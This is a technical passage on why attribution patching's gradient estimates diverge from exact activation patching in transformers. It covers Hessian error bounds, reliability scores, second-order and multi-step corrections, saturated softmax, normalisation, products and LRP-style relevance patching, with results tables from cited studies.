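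SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks, including some that APD couldn't decompose correctly. We can't tell from this how much of APD's trouble came from its gradient scores, because SPD also removed k and used much smaller pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues blame a badly chosen k for one incorrect APD result.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 successor to a whole language model. The method keeps the removal-based definition but also trains against adversarial removals, which are chosen to do as much damage as possible, because random removals can miss harmful combinations.

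## When does a gradient mispredict a finite change?

Attribution patching assumes a constant slope, so its error comes from changes in the slope. We can write a formula for that error.

### The error is a change in slope

Let φ(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric when the activation has moved a fraction t of the way from its base value to its source value. Later layers recompute, and everything else in the base run stays as it was. The slope of φ at t is ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, and at t = 0 this is the attribution-patching estimate. The measured effect is φ(1) − φ(0), which equals the average slope over the whole path. Therefore

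measured effect − estimate = average slope along the path − slope at the start

If the slope changes at a constant rate c, it has changed by c at the end of the path and by c/2 on average, so the error is c/2. The rate c is the second derivative of φ, which equals δᵀHδ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix whose entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope for entry i of the activation changes as entry j moves. Written out,

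δᵀHδ = Σ_i Σ_j δ_i H_ij δ_j

This is a single number, however many entries the activation has.

In the earlier network with y = 3h₁ + h₂², the second activation moves from 2 to 1, so δ = −1. The second derivative of h₂² is 2, which gives an error of ½ × (−1) × 2 × (−1) = 1. This matches the difference between the measured effect of −3 and the estimate of −4.

The off-diagonal entries of H can also contribute to the error. Suppose a component's activation has two entries, u and v, the metric is M = uv, and the patch moves both entries from 0 to 1. Both slopes are zero at the start, so the estimate is 0, but the measured effect is 1. M is linear in each entry alone, so the diagonal of H is zero. Each off-diagonal entry is 1, so δᵀHδ = 2, and half of this equals the difference between the measured effect and the estimate.

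In most networks the Hessian also changes along the path, which adds a remainder Φ:

measured effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ, where |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang prove this bound under two assumptions:

- The metric has continuous second derivatives near every point on the straight line from a to a + δ.
- Along that line, the Hessian differs from its starting value by at most L₃ times the distance covered. The size of a difference between two Hessians is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1.

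The factor of 1/6 comes from integrating these differences along the path. At a fraction t of the way, the distance covered is t‖δ‖, so the second derivative of φ has changed by at most L₃t‖δ‖³. This change affects the slope only over the remaining 1 − t of the path, so it has weight 1 − t in the error. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6. For h₂² the Hessian is constant, so L₃ = 0 and there is no remainder.

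The GELU and the softmax are smooth, and so is normalisation as long as the spread it divides by isn't zero. A finite L₃ therefore exists for the usual transformers, but nobody knows its value for a given patch. Zhang and Wang estimated it by computing Hessian information at the start, middle and end of each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It would hold for all of them with the true L₃, but three samples can miss where the Hessian changes fastest. The bound shows how the error grows with the size of the patch, but it can't guarantee that an individual estimate is accurate.

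### When the estimate is exact or nearly exact

The gradient estimate is exact for a patch of any size if the metric is a linear function of the component's activation, because the slope never changes. The function only needs to be linear between the base and source activations. For example, a GELU neuron's output is almost linear in its input over that range if the input is strongly positive in both runs. In GPT-2 small, a logit difference is close to linear in the outputs of the last layer's neurons, since the final normalisation is the only nonlinear step between them and the logits. An estimate can also be exact by chance, if the slope rises and falls between the two activations but its average equals its value at the base activation.

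*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about activation patching itself. A component's effect can depend on which of the two prompts the rest of the network is processing. The difference between the two effects equals the component's change, times an averaged Hessian, times the change in everything that bypasses the component. This difference is zero if the downstream network is linear over that range, so linearity would also make noising and denoising agree.

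When the path is curved, a smaller patch reduces the relative error. Halving δ halves the estimate but divides the quadratic term by four, so the error as a share of the estimate roughly halves. Estimates can be very accurate for small patches, such as those to sparse-autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang split the residual stream of GPT-2 small into these features at two layers and measured the effects of about 2,500 features at each. The correlation between estimates and measured effects was at least 0.9996. When they patched the whole stream, on a different set of prompts, the median error was 42.1%.

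No single length of δ counts as small in every model. The median length for attention heads was 0.73 in GPT-2 small and 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B, yet the median errors were similar, at 5.1% and 7.4%. The error depends on how far the activation moves compared with the distance over which the gradient changes. It also depends on what replaces the activation. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the median error for heads was 4.9% when the new activation came from another prompt and 13.2% when it was zero. In Pythia-410M the order was reversed, with 13.3% for another prompt and 9.4% for zero.

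### The neuron's curvature and the network's

H describes the curvature of the metric, so it depends on everything between the component and the output. For a neuron with input z and activation function f, the second derivative f″(z) takes almost no computation, but it is a poor substitute for H. Zhang and Wang compared it with the second derivative of the metric with respect to z in three model families. The metric's second derivative was between 2 and 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Adding ½f″(z)δ² to the estimate as a correction produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

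They conclude from this that the main error comes from the downstream network, not from the nonlinearity at the component. This must be right for attention heads, because the patch replaces a head's output after the attention weights have mixed the values. The next operation is a linear map, so all the curvature is further downstream.

For neurons I don't think the conclusion follows. Write the neuron's output as b = f(z), and let M′ and M″ be the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to b. The chain rule gives

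d²M/dz² = M′(b) · f″(z) + M″(b) · f′(z)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by M′(b), which measures how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output. The second is the downstream curvature. The shortcut leaves out M′(b), which differs greatly between neurons and can be positive or negative, so we should expect a weak correlation and a poor correction even if everything downstream were linear.

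The paper's measurements suggest that the activation function causes most of the error for neurons. In a GELU network, patching a neuron's input has the same measured effect as patching its output, because the GELU turns the source input into the source output. The estimates differ because only the estimate at the input extrapolates through the GELU. The median error was 35.4% at the input and 6.2% at the output in Pythia-2.8B, and 35.2% and 4.3% in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction reduced the input error in Pythia-410M to 11.7%, which is still higher than the uncorrected error at the output.

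### A score for unreliable estimates

The quadratic term is the leading part of the error, so its size relative to the estimate indicates how far to trust the estimate. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score as

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. For h₂, the score is 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25, and the estimate of −4 is off by 1, which is also 25%. The two match exactly because the remainder is zero. Otherwise, the score can differ from the true relative error by up to L₃‖δ‖³ / (6 |estimate|).

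They tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were bad (precision).

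These figures imply that about 16% of the estimates were bad, but only about 3% of those below the threshold, so a low score is fairly reassuring. A very high score is less informative than it looks. About 31% of the good estimates were above the threshold, so among pairs of one bad and one good estimate, only the bad one was flagged in 0.89 × 0.69 ≈ 0.62 of pairs. Given the AUC, at most another 0.08 of pairs were in the right order. Both estimates were flagged in 0.89 × 0.31 ≈ 0.27 of pairs, so when both were flagged, the bad one scored higher less than a third of the time. On this evidence, the threshold works as a filter, but the scores aren't reliable for ranking the flagged components.

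Many of the mistakes involve components that have little effect. When Zhang and Wang grouped the components into quarters by the size of their measured effects, the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest, for all the models in that test. Grouping them by the length of δ instead gave the same result. Relative error is unstable when the effect is close to zero, because a tiny absolute error can be a large percentage of it.

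### Adding the second-order term

The obvious repair is to add ½δᵀHδ to the estimate. For an activation as wide as GPT-2 small's residual stream, H has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but there is no need to compute them all. The correction only needs the product Hδ, which has 768 entries. Software for computing gradients can find this Hessian-vector product directly:

1. Run the base prompt and compute the gradient ∇M(a), keeping a record of the operations used.
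2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, treating δ as a constant. The result is the ordinary estimate.
3. Run backpropagation again, from this number back to the activation. The result is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it and add it to the estimate.

For h₂, the gradient is 2h₂, so its product with δ = −1 is −2h₂, which equals −4 at the base. Differentiating −2h₂ gives Hδ = −2. Multiplying this by δ and halving the result gives 1, so the corrected estimate is −4 + 1 = −3, which matches the measured effect.

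The correction uses one forward and two backward passes. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang timed it at 2.2 seconds per prompt, against 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning research blog, suggests that running time depends heavily on the software. It measured Hessian-vector products for network weights, the case that arises in training. A product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the JAX library, but four to five times as long for two transformers in PyTorch. Differentiating a backward pass also takes more memory, because the software must store that pass's intermediate values too.

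Removing the quadratic term leaves the remainder Φ as the error. This is an improvement unless Φ has the opposite sign and is more than half as large as the quadratic term, in which case the correction overshoots. That can easily happen on a curve that flattens out. For example, if M(a) = 1 − e^(−a) and a moves from 0 to 3, the measured effect is 0.95. The slope at the start is 1, so the plain estimate is 3. The second derivative there is −1, so the correction is ½ × (−1) × 9 = −4.5. The new estimate is −1.5, which is further from the measured effect than the plain estimate and has the wrong sign.

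Zhang and Wang's multi-step version avoids this by splitting the patch into K equal steps. At each step it runs the network with the activation moved to that point, computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product, and adds the linear and quadratic terms for that step. Each step is K times shorter than the full patch, so its remainder bound is K³ times smaller, and the bounds for all K steps add up to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Five steps take five times as much computation as one and make the total bound 25 times smaller. In the example, five steps give an estimate of 0.88.

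### What the corrections achieved

Zhang and Wang tested both versions on attention heads in several language models. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the full range of measured effects:

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
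| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

On the indirect-object task, five steps removed more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, which is the overshoot in the example above. Zhang and Wang had predicted problems in that case because the patches were too large for a single expansion.

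The factual-recall results are harder to explain. If missing curvature caused all of the error, more steps should have removed most of it, but the five-step version barely improved on one step. Averaging gradients along each head's path must approach the measured effect as the number of gradients grows, yet averaging ten still left an error of 63.91% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. These two very different calculations left almost the same error, which suggests that most of it isn't an ordinary Taylor remainder. The same is true of the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, where the error stayed near 18% even with 35 gradients per head. The metric might change very abruptly on a short stretch that the sampled points miss, or the gradient calculation and the patch might differ in some detail of what they alter, but the paper's results don't show which explanation is correct.

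A different test on factual prompts gave better results. Zhang and Wang swapped whole landmarks, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", whereas the factual-recall tests in the table put a random token at one position. One correction step reduced the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 small and 59% in Pythia-410M. The results differ partly because an average over all heads includes many with small effects, which are easier to correct than the top five.

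More accurate magnitudes improved the rankings only slightly. Kendall's τ between estimated and measured effects rose from 0.719 to 0.734 on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, and went from 0.568 to 0.567 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A few important heads did change rank substantially. For the repeated-name head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, one correction step raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The measured effect was 0.765. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, although the error was 3.4 times the uncorrected estimate.

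### When patching is cheaper than correcting

A second-order correction to one component's estimated effect takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while measuring the effect exactly takes a single forward pass. The correction can therefore save computation only if one Hessian-vector product can be used for many components at once, as one gradient can.

Zhang and Wang describe such a shared calculation. They put the patch differences of all components into one long vector, compute a single product and read off each component's part. For component i, however, this gives

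δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

Only the first term belongs in the correction for patching component i alone. The others come from several components changing together. If M = h₁h₂ and both activations go from 0 to 1, patching either one alone has no effect and needs no correction, yet the shared product gives each a correction of ½. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a later paper by Zhang, Wang and Minxing Zheng, measured the size of these extra terms in Qwen3-8B. Their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) was typically 5.8 times the component's own term among 32 heads, and 77.2 times among all 1,152.

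*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports the compute needed for the per-head calculation, but credits the shared calculation for making the method practical on models with 8 billion parameters or more. The per-head calculation gives the correct second-order term, but it takes more compute than patching. The shared one takes little compute but mixes interactions into that term.

The later paper timed the corrections on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. It corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. On the indirect-object task, one-step correction took 19 seconds per layer and reduced the total error from 1.47% of the total effect to 1.32%. Five steps took 169 seconds and reduced it to 1.31%. Patching every neuron in the layer took 125 seconds and left no error. On the other two tasks, patching every neuron took 53 and 69 seconds, while five-step correction again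 took about 169. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, which run efficiently in batches.

The reliability score has a similar problem. Zhang and Wang recommend computing it for every component and correcting only the flagged ones, and they report that this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation on one task. But the score contains δᵀHδ, and half of δᵀHδ is the one-step correction. Once the score is computed, applying that correction takes almost no extra computation. Flagging therefore saves computation only if the next step is a multi-step correction or an exact patch, and the exact patch is the better choice when there is enough compute to run it.

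### When no derivative gives a warning

The plain estimate, the one-step correction and the reliability score all rely on derivatives at the base activation, which describe the function only near that point. All three can fail together, as the ReLU shows. This activation function outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so moving its input from −1 to 2 raises its output from 0 to 2. The plain and corrected estimates of this change are both 0, because the slope and all higher derivatives are zero at −1. The error bound doesn't apply, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input reaches zero, so there is no Hessian there.

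Zhang and Wang flag any component whose estimate is exactly zero, so their procedure would catch this case, although the correction would still add nothing. The procedure would miss the error if a weak linear path made the estimate nonzero. For example, if the metric is 0.1z + ReLU(z), the estimate is 0.3 and the curvature is zero. The reliability score is then zero, the best possible value, but the measured effect is 2.3.

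The multi-step version does better because it evaluates gradients further along the path. With five steps on the plain ReLU, the steps begin at −1, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, where the slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Each step has length 0.6, so the estimate is 1.8. This is 0.2 too low because the step from −0.4 to 0.2 crosses zero but uses only the slope at its start, which is 0.

A network built from ReLUs and linear maps is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee point out in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) that Hessian-based methods therefore detect no interactions in such networks. They replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, the smooth function (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead smooths the whole network's output by averaging it over random nearby inputs.

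Heavier smoothing follows the ReLU less closely, but it lets the derivatives at the base activation reflect the bend. For the move from −1 to 2, the one-step correction gives 1.69 on a SoftPlus with β = 1, reasonably close to the ReLU's change of 2. With β = 10, the SoftPlus follows the ReLU much more closely, but the corrected estimate falls to about 0.002 because the smoothing around the bend barely reaches the base activation.

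The same failure can occur with smooth activation functions. Suppose a GELU neuron has a weak linear path beside it, so that the metric is 0.1z + GELU(z), and z moves from −4 to 2. The estimate is 0.60, the quadratic correction is −0.03 and the score is about 0.06, well below the threshold of 0.3. The measured effect is 2.55. Every assumption behind the error bound holds here, but the bound only guarantees a remainder below about 28, which is too loose to be useful.

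Whole language models show similar behaviour. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the residual stream after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply as the stream crossed a boundary. A single boundary typically separated two prompts, even though hundreds or thousands of gates switched on or off along the way. Untrained models had no stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also treats this robustness to small changes as an established property of language models and calls it "activation plateaus". It cites earlier work that found the plateaus more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

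On a plateau the gradient is small, so attribution patching would underestimate the effect of any patch that crosses the boundary. However, those experiments changed the entire residual stream at an early layer, and a patch to one head changes the stream much less. Many patches to the full stream also seem to be less extreme than the plateau case. In Zhang and Wang's measurements on GPT-2 small, a single correction step reduced the median error for the residual stream from 42.1% to 14.2%, which could not happen if the typical patch started on a perfectly flat region.

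## Which transformer operations mislead the gradient, and can the backward pass be changed?

Three operations in a transformer can introduce enough curvature to make gradient estimates badly wrong: the softmax in attention, normalisation, and the multiplication of two activations that both depend on the patched component. The algebra of each is simple enough to show what goes wrong, and it suggests fixing the error by either recomputing the operation exactly or changing the rule that backpropagation applies to it.

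### Saturated attention

Suppose we patch the key at position j in one attention head. For any one query, only the score s_j changes. If C is the sum of exp(s_k) over the other positions, the weight on position j is

w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_j) + C) = σ(s_j − log C)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which is nearly flat where its value is close to 0 or 1 and steep in between. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)).

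Let z = 6 in the base run, so that the head puts 99.8% of its weight on position j. Moving z to −2 lowers the weight to 12%, a change of −0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a change of −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, which is about 45 times too small. Adding the second-order term improves the prediction only to −0.10. Other starting points give different errors:

| z in base run | z in source run | True change in weight | Gradient's prediction |
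|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| −6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The prediction for the move from −2 to 6 is nearly right because the slope at −2 happens to be close to the average slope over the move. For a move of the same size starting from 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, the gradient predicts a final weight of 2.5, although no weight can exceed 1.

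The choice of base prompt therefore matters a lot for queries and keys. If a head attends strongly to one token in the base run, attribution patching can miss the query and key responsible. Swapping the two prompts may reveal them, but the method then estimates a different effect.

Attribution patching ranked some queries and keys in Pythia-12B too low, and saturation probably explains many of these errors. Kramár and colleagues found that patching many of these queries and keys greatly changed an attention weight.

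### Recomputing the softmax

Plain attribution patching draws one straight line from a query or key all the way to the metric. Kramár and colleagues instead calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from the weights onwards:

repaired estimate = Σ_k (w′_k − w_k) · ∂M/∂w_k

Here w′ is the set of weights after the patch. Suppose the metric has a slope of 5 with respect to the weight in the first row of the table and doesn't depend on the other weights. The plain estimate is 5 × (−0.02) = −0.1, and the repaired one is 5 × (−0.88) = −4.4.

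The gradient estimate for queries is easy to correct. A query affects the attention weights only at its own position, so one extra attention calculation, with queries from the source run and keys from the base run, gives the patched weights for every query at once.

Keys are harder because every later position attends to them. With T tokens, there are T keys to patch, up to T queries that use each key, and up to T weights to recompute for each query, so the direct method needs on the order of T³ operations per head. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using the fact that when one score changes, the softmax keeps the other weights in the same proportions to one another.

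For example, let the weights be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and let a patch lower the first score by 1.25. The first weight falls to 0.4. The other two now share 0.6 instead of 0.3, so both double, to 0.4 and 0.2. The whole set of new weights follows from the first one, which the sigmoid gives directly:

w′_j = σ(log(w_j / (1 − w_j)) + change in s_j)

Repairing all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. In the Pythia-12B test, it greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that the method ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for attention components, whether there is one prompt pair or many. Values don't need it because a head's output is linear in its values once the attention weights are fixed. The estimate is still linear after the attention weights, so the repair doesn't correct errors from curvature there.

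The same idea works for an edge that ends at an MLP neuron. The linear approximation estimates only the neuron's new input, and the exact activation function then gives its new output. This adds no multiplications if each neuron is a separate node. Correcting the scores of edges into queries and keys takes more computation, because each upstream component changes the query or key differently and needs its own softmax. On a 15-token prompt, scoring those edges takes about eight times as many multiplications as the plain method.

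### Normalisation

In its simplest form, normalisation divides a vector by its length, y = x/‖x‖. The gradient predicts that a change δ in x will change y by

(δ − the part of δ that points along x) / ‖x‖

The gradient ignores the part of a change δ that lies along x, because stretching a vector doesn't change its direction. This is correct when we only stretch x, but it fails when we replace x by zero. Then δ = −x, which lies entirely along x, so the gradient predicts a change of exactly 0.

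A normalisation layer adds a tiny constant to its divisor, so a zero input gives a zero output. If the residual stream after the last layer gives "Mary" a logit 3 higher than "John", replacing that stream with zero removes the difference, provided that the final steps have no bias terms. The measured effect is therefore −3, but the gradient-based estimate is almost 0. At earlier layers, the stream also bypasses each block without being normalised, so the full estimate needn't be 0, but the part that passes through each block's normalisation has the same error.

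Replacement by zero is an extreme case. The gradient also fails in the more ordinary case where the source vector has the same length as the base vector but points in another direction. Let the base vector be (1, 0) and the source vector (0, 1), so δ = (−1, 1). The gradient estimate drops the −1 and keeps the 1, which adds the new content without removing the old. The predicted output is therefore (1, 1), while the real output is (0, 1).

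This example resembles patching a whole residual stream more than patching one head, which changes the stream's direction only slightly. Nanda therefore recommended treating the divisor as a constant when patching large components. The predicted output is then the source vector divided by the base vector's length, which is exact when the source and base vectors have the same length.

Kramár and colleagues worked out when freezing the divisor helps in this simplified setting. Freezing gives a better estimate whenever the angle between the source vector and x is more than 60°, unless the source vector extends further along x than x itself does. For small patches, freezing mostly makes the estimate worse. For example, if x is (1, 0) and the source vector is (1.1, 0), the normalised vector doesn't change. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts no change, but the frozen version predicts a 10%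 increase. They expected freezing to help for residual streams but generally not for heads and neurons, and left the experiment to others.

This algebra shows how normalisation can make an estimate inaccurate, but not how much of the observed error normalisation causes. In GPT-2 small, residual-stream estimates were about as accurate after fine-tuning had removed the model's normalisation as before, so freezing the divisor alone is unlikely to fix them.

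### Products

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the problem with products. The query is 4x and the key is 5x, so their product, the attention score, is A = 20x². At x = 3, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is 180. Setting x to zero lowers the score by 180.

The gradient is 40x = 120, which gives an estimated fall of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true value. Half of this comes from the query falling by 12 while the key stays at 15, and half from the key falling by 15 while the query stays at 12. But once the query has reached zero, changing the key has no further effect.

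The obvious repair is to halve the gradient at each product, which Edin and colleagues do. It works perfectly here, but only because the source value is zero:

| x moves from 3 to | True change in A | Gradient | Halved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
| 1.5 | −135 | −180 | −90 |
| 2.9 | −11.8 | −12 | −6 |
| 6 | 540 | 360 | 180 |

For a step of size δ, the correct multiplier on the gradient estimate is 1 + δ/(2x), which is ½ for complete removal and close to 1 for a small step. For a step halfway to zero, the multiplier is ¾, so the full and halved gradient estimates are equally wrong. If the step makes x grow, the full estimate is already too small, and halving it increases the error.

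Halving the gradient also assumes that both factors depend on the patched component. If a head's output affects only the query, the score is linear in that output and the ordinary gradient is exact, so halving it introduces a 50% error. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse for single components, since one may contribute much more to the query than to the key.

A further problem is that, with three factors, the scores can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, splitting the total equally at each product gives the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the result by 24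 in either case.

You et al. confirmed this in two small attention networks without a softmax, which computed the same function but grouped their multiplications differently. The correlation between the two networks' scores was 0.79, but it would have been 1 if the method depended only on the function.

### A different set of backward rules

Freezing a divisor and halving a product are rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods for explaining which parts of an input led to a network's output. LRP starts from an output score and passes it backwards, splitting it at each layer among the activations that produced it. The amount an activation receives is its relevance. Ideally, each layer's relevances add up to the original score, a property called conservation.

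We can write an activation's relevance as the activation times a coefficient, which plays the same part as the gradient in gradient times activation. To compute the coefficients, software runs ordinary backpropagation but treats parts of some operations as constants. The forward pass doesn't change. The main rules for a transformer are:

| Operation | What the ordinary gradient includes | Altered rule |
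|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Changes in the vector and in the divisor | Hold the divisor at its base value |
| Attention | Changes in the values and in the weights | Hold the weights at their base values |
| Activation function | The local slope | Use output divided by input as a fixed multiplier |
| Product of two activations | The effect through each factor | Halve both effects |
| Linear map | The map's weights | No change in the basic version |

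The activation-function rule writes GELU(z) as z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and holds Φ(z) constant. At z = −1, Φ is 0.16, while the GELU's true slope is −0.08. If a neuron's input moves from −1 to 2, its output rises by 2.11. The gradient predicts a change of −0.25, which has the wrong sign, while the fixed multiplier predicts 0.48, which has the right sign but is much too small. The multiplier always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the slope ranges from −0.13 to 1.13.

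Each of these rules is exact when the operation's input goes to zero, which explains much of their behaviour. Dividing a GELU's output by its input gives the average slope between zero and the current input, which is the slope needed to predict the effect of removing that input. Freezing the divisor gives the right answer when a stream is replaced by zero, and halving does so when x goes from 3 to 0. Conservation is the same property for a whole layer. If the relevances add up to the output score, the method predicts that removing the entire layer will remove the entire score.

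The altered rules lose accuracy on small changes. An ordinary gradient's relative error shrinks with the patch, as long as the slope at the start isn't zero, but the altered rules don't guarantee this. For a tiny step, halving is still wrong by a factor of about two, and the GELU multiplier at −1 has the wrong sign. The rules should therefore help most with large replacements and least where the gradient already works well.

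Edin and colleagues tested two of the rules by removing each from their own method, GIM, which also changes the softmax gradient to allow for interactions between attention scores. For this test they scored input words instead of internal components, and measured how far the model's prediction fell when they replaced the highest-scoring words with blanks. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the full method scored 0.59 (higher is better), compared with 0.37 without the frozen divisor and 0.09 without halving. In Qwen-2.5-3B, halving again helped, but removing the frozen divisor slightly raised the score, from 0.61 to 0.67. Replacing a word with a blank is a large change, so this test suits rules that are exact for removal.

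### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, applied the altered rules to attribution patching. Their method, relevance patching, multiplies the patch difference by the LRP coefficient instead of the gradient:

estimate = coefficient · δ

It needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass. They tested it on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, swapping the two names to make each pair. For each layer, they compared the estimates with exact patches of the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the measured effects to two decimal places, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching:

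| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
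| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

The correlation rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains for attention outputs were usually small, since most of those estimates were already good, and in GPT-2 Small the correlation fell slightly. We would expect roughly this pattern from rules that suit large replacements. The weakest results were for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, where relevance patching was better than attribution patching but still not accurate.

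Some of the largest gains may come from only a few components. Nanda had already found that attribution patching fails on the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, and Jafari and colleagues' plots show relevance patching doing much better there. Since one large effect can dominate a Pearson correlation, the rise from 0.20 to 0.99 doesn't mean that the estimates improved equally in every layer.

The experiment tested only whole layer outputs, so it doesn't tell us whether relevance patching is better for single heads, whose patches are smaller.

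It is also unclear which rule produced the gains. Jafari and colleagues used the frozen divisor and the fixed activation multiplier in all eight models. They halved products only in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whose MLP blocks multiply two activations together, and they didn't freeze attention weights in any model. The gains in GPT-2 and Pythia must therefore come from the normalisation rule, the activation rule or both. The activation rule probably matters more in GPT-2 small, since removing normalisation from that model had barely changed the accuracy of its residual-stream estimates. Confirming this would require testing each rule separately.

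Relevance patching in this form still uses the ordinary gradient of the softmax, so saturated attention remains a problem. A researcher could in principle combine it with the query-key repair, since the two methods change different steps.

In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They found the circuits on 300 examples and measured faithfulness on 100 others. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's performance when every component outside it takes its average value. Relevance patching gave circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed several times as much compute because it averaged gradients at ten points. When the components were neurons, relevance patching did somewhat better.

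### What freezing attention leaves out

Holding attention weights constant has a more serious drawback than the other rules do. Queries and keys affect the output only through these weights, so every query and key gets a score of exactly zero. Any effect that reaches the output through queries and keys also gets a score of zero.

In the indirect-object circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads' effect on a Name Mover's query is central to the behaviour, but a method that froze attention would give it almost no credit. Edin and colleagues object to freezing attention for this reason. Jafari and colleagues got good results on the indirect-object task without freezing attention, so their results are not evidence for doing so.

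A study by You and colleagues provides evidence on the other side. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model that reads a whole text at once, to classify text as positive or negative. They compared two versions of LRP with the effect of masking each token in turn. One version froze the attention weights. The other passed relevance through the softmax and split it equally at products. On single sentences from film reviews, the frozen version had a correlation of 0.52 with the measured effects, against 0.22 for the other. On full reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The improvement came mainly from freezing the middle and later layers.

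One explanation is that estimating an effect from the local derivative can be worse than having no estimate. When the attention scores are large but similar, the weights look evenly spread and the derivative poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

The sentiment of a short sentence probably depends mostly on the content of a few words, which travels through the values, whereas the indirect-object task depends on where the Name Movers attend. You and colleagues also scored input tokens, not components, and didn't compare the frozen version with the ordinary gradient. Their results suggest that freezing attention may be a reasonable approximation for some tasks, but it can't be right for a component that works by directing attention.

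### Attribution graphs

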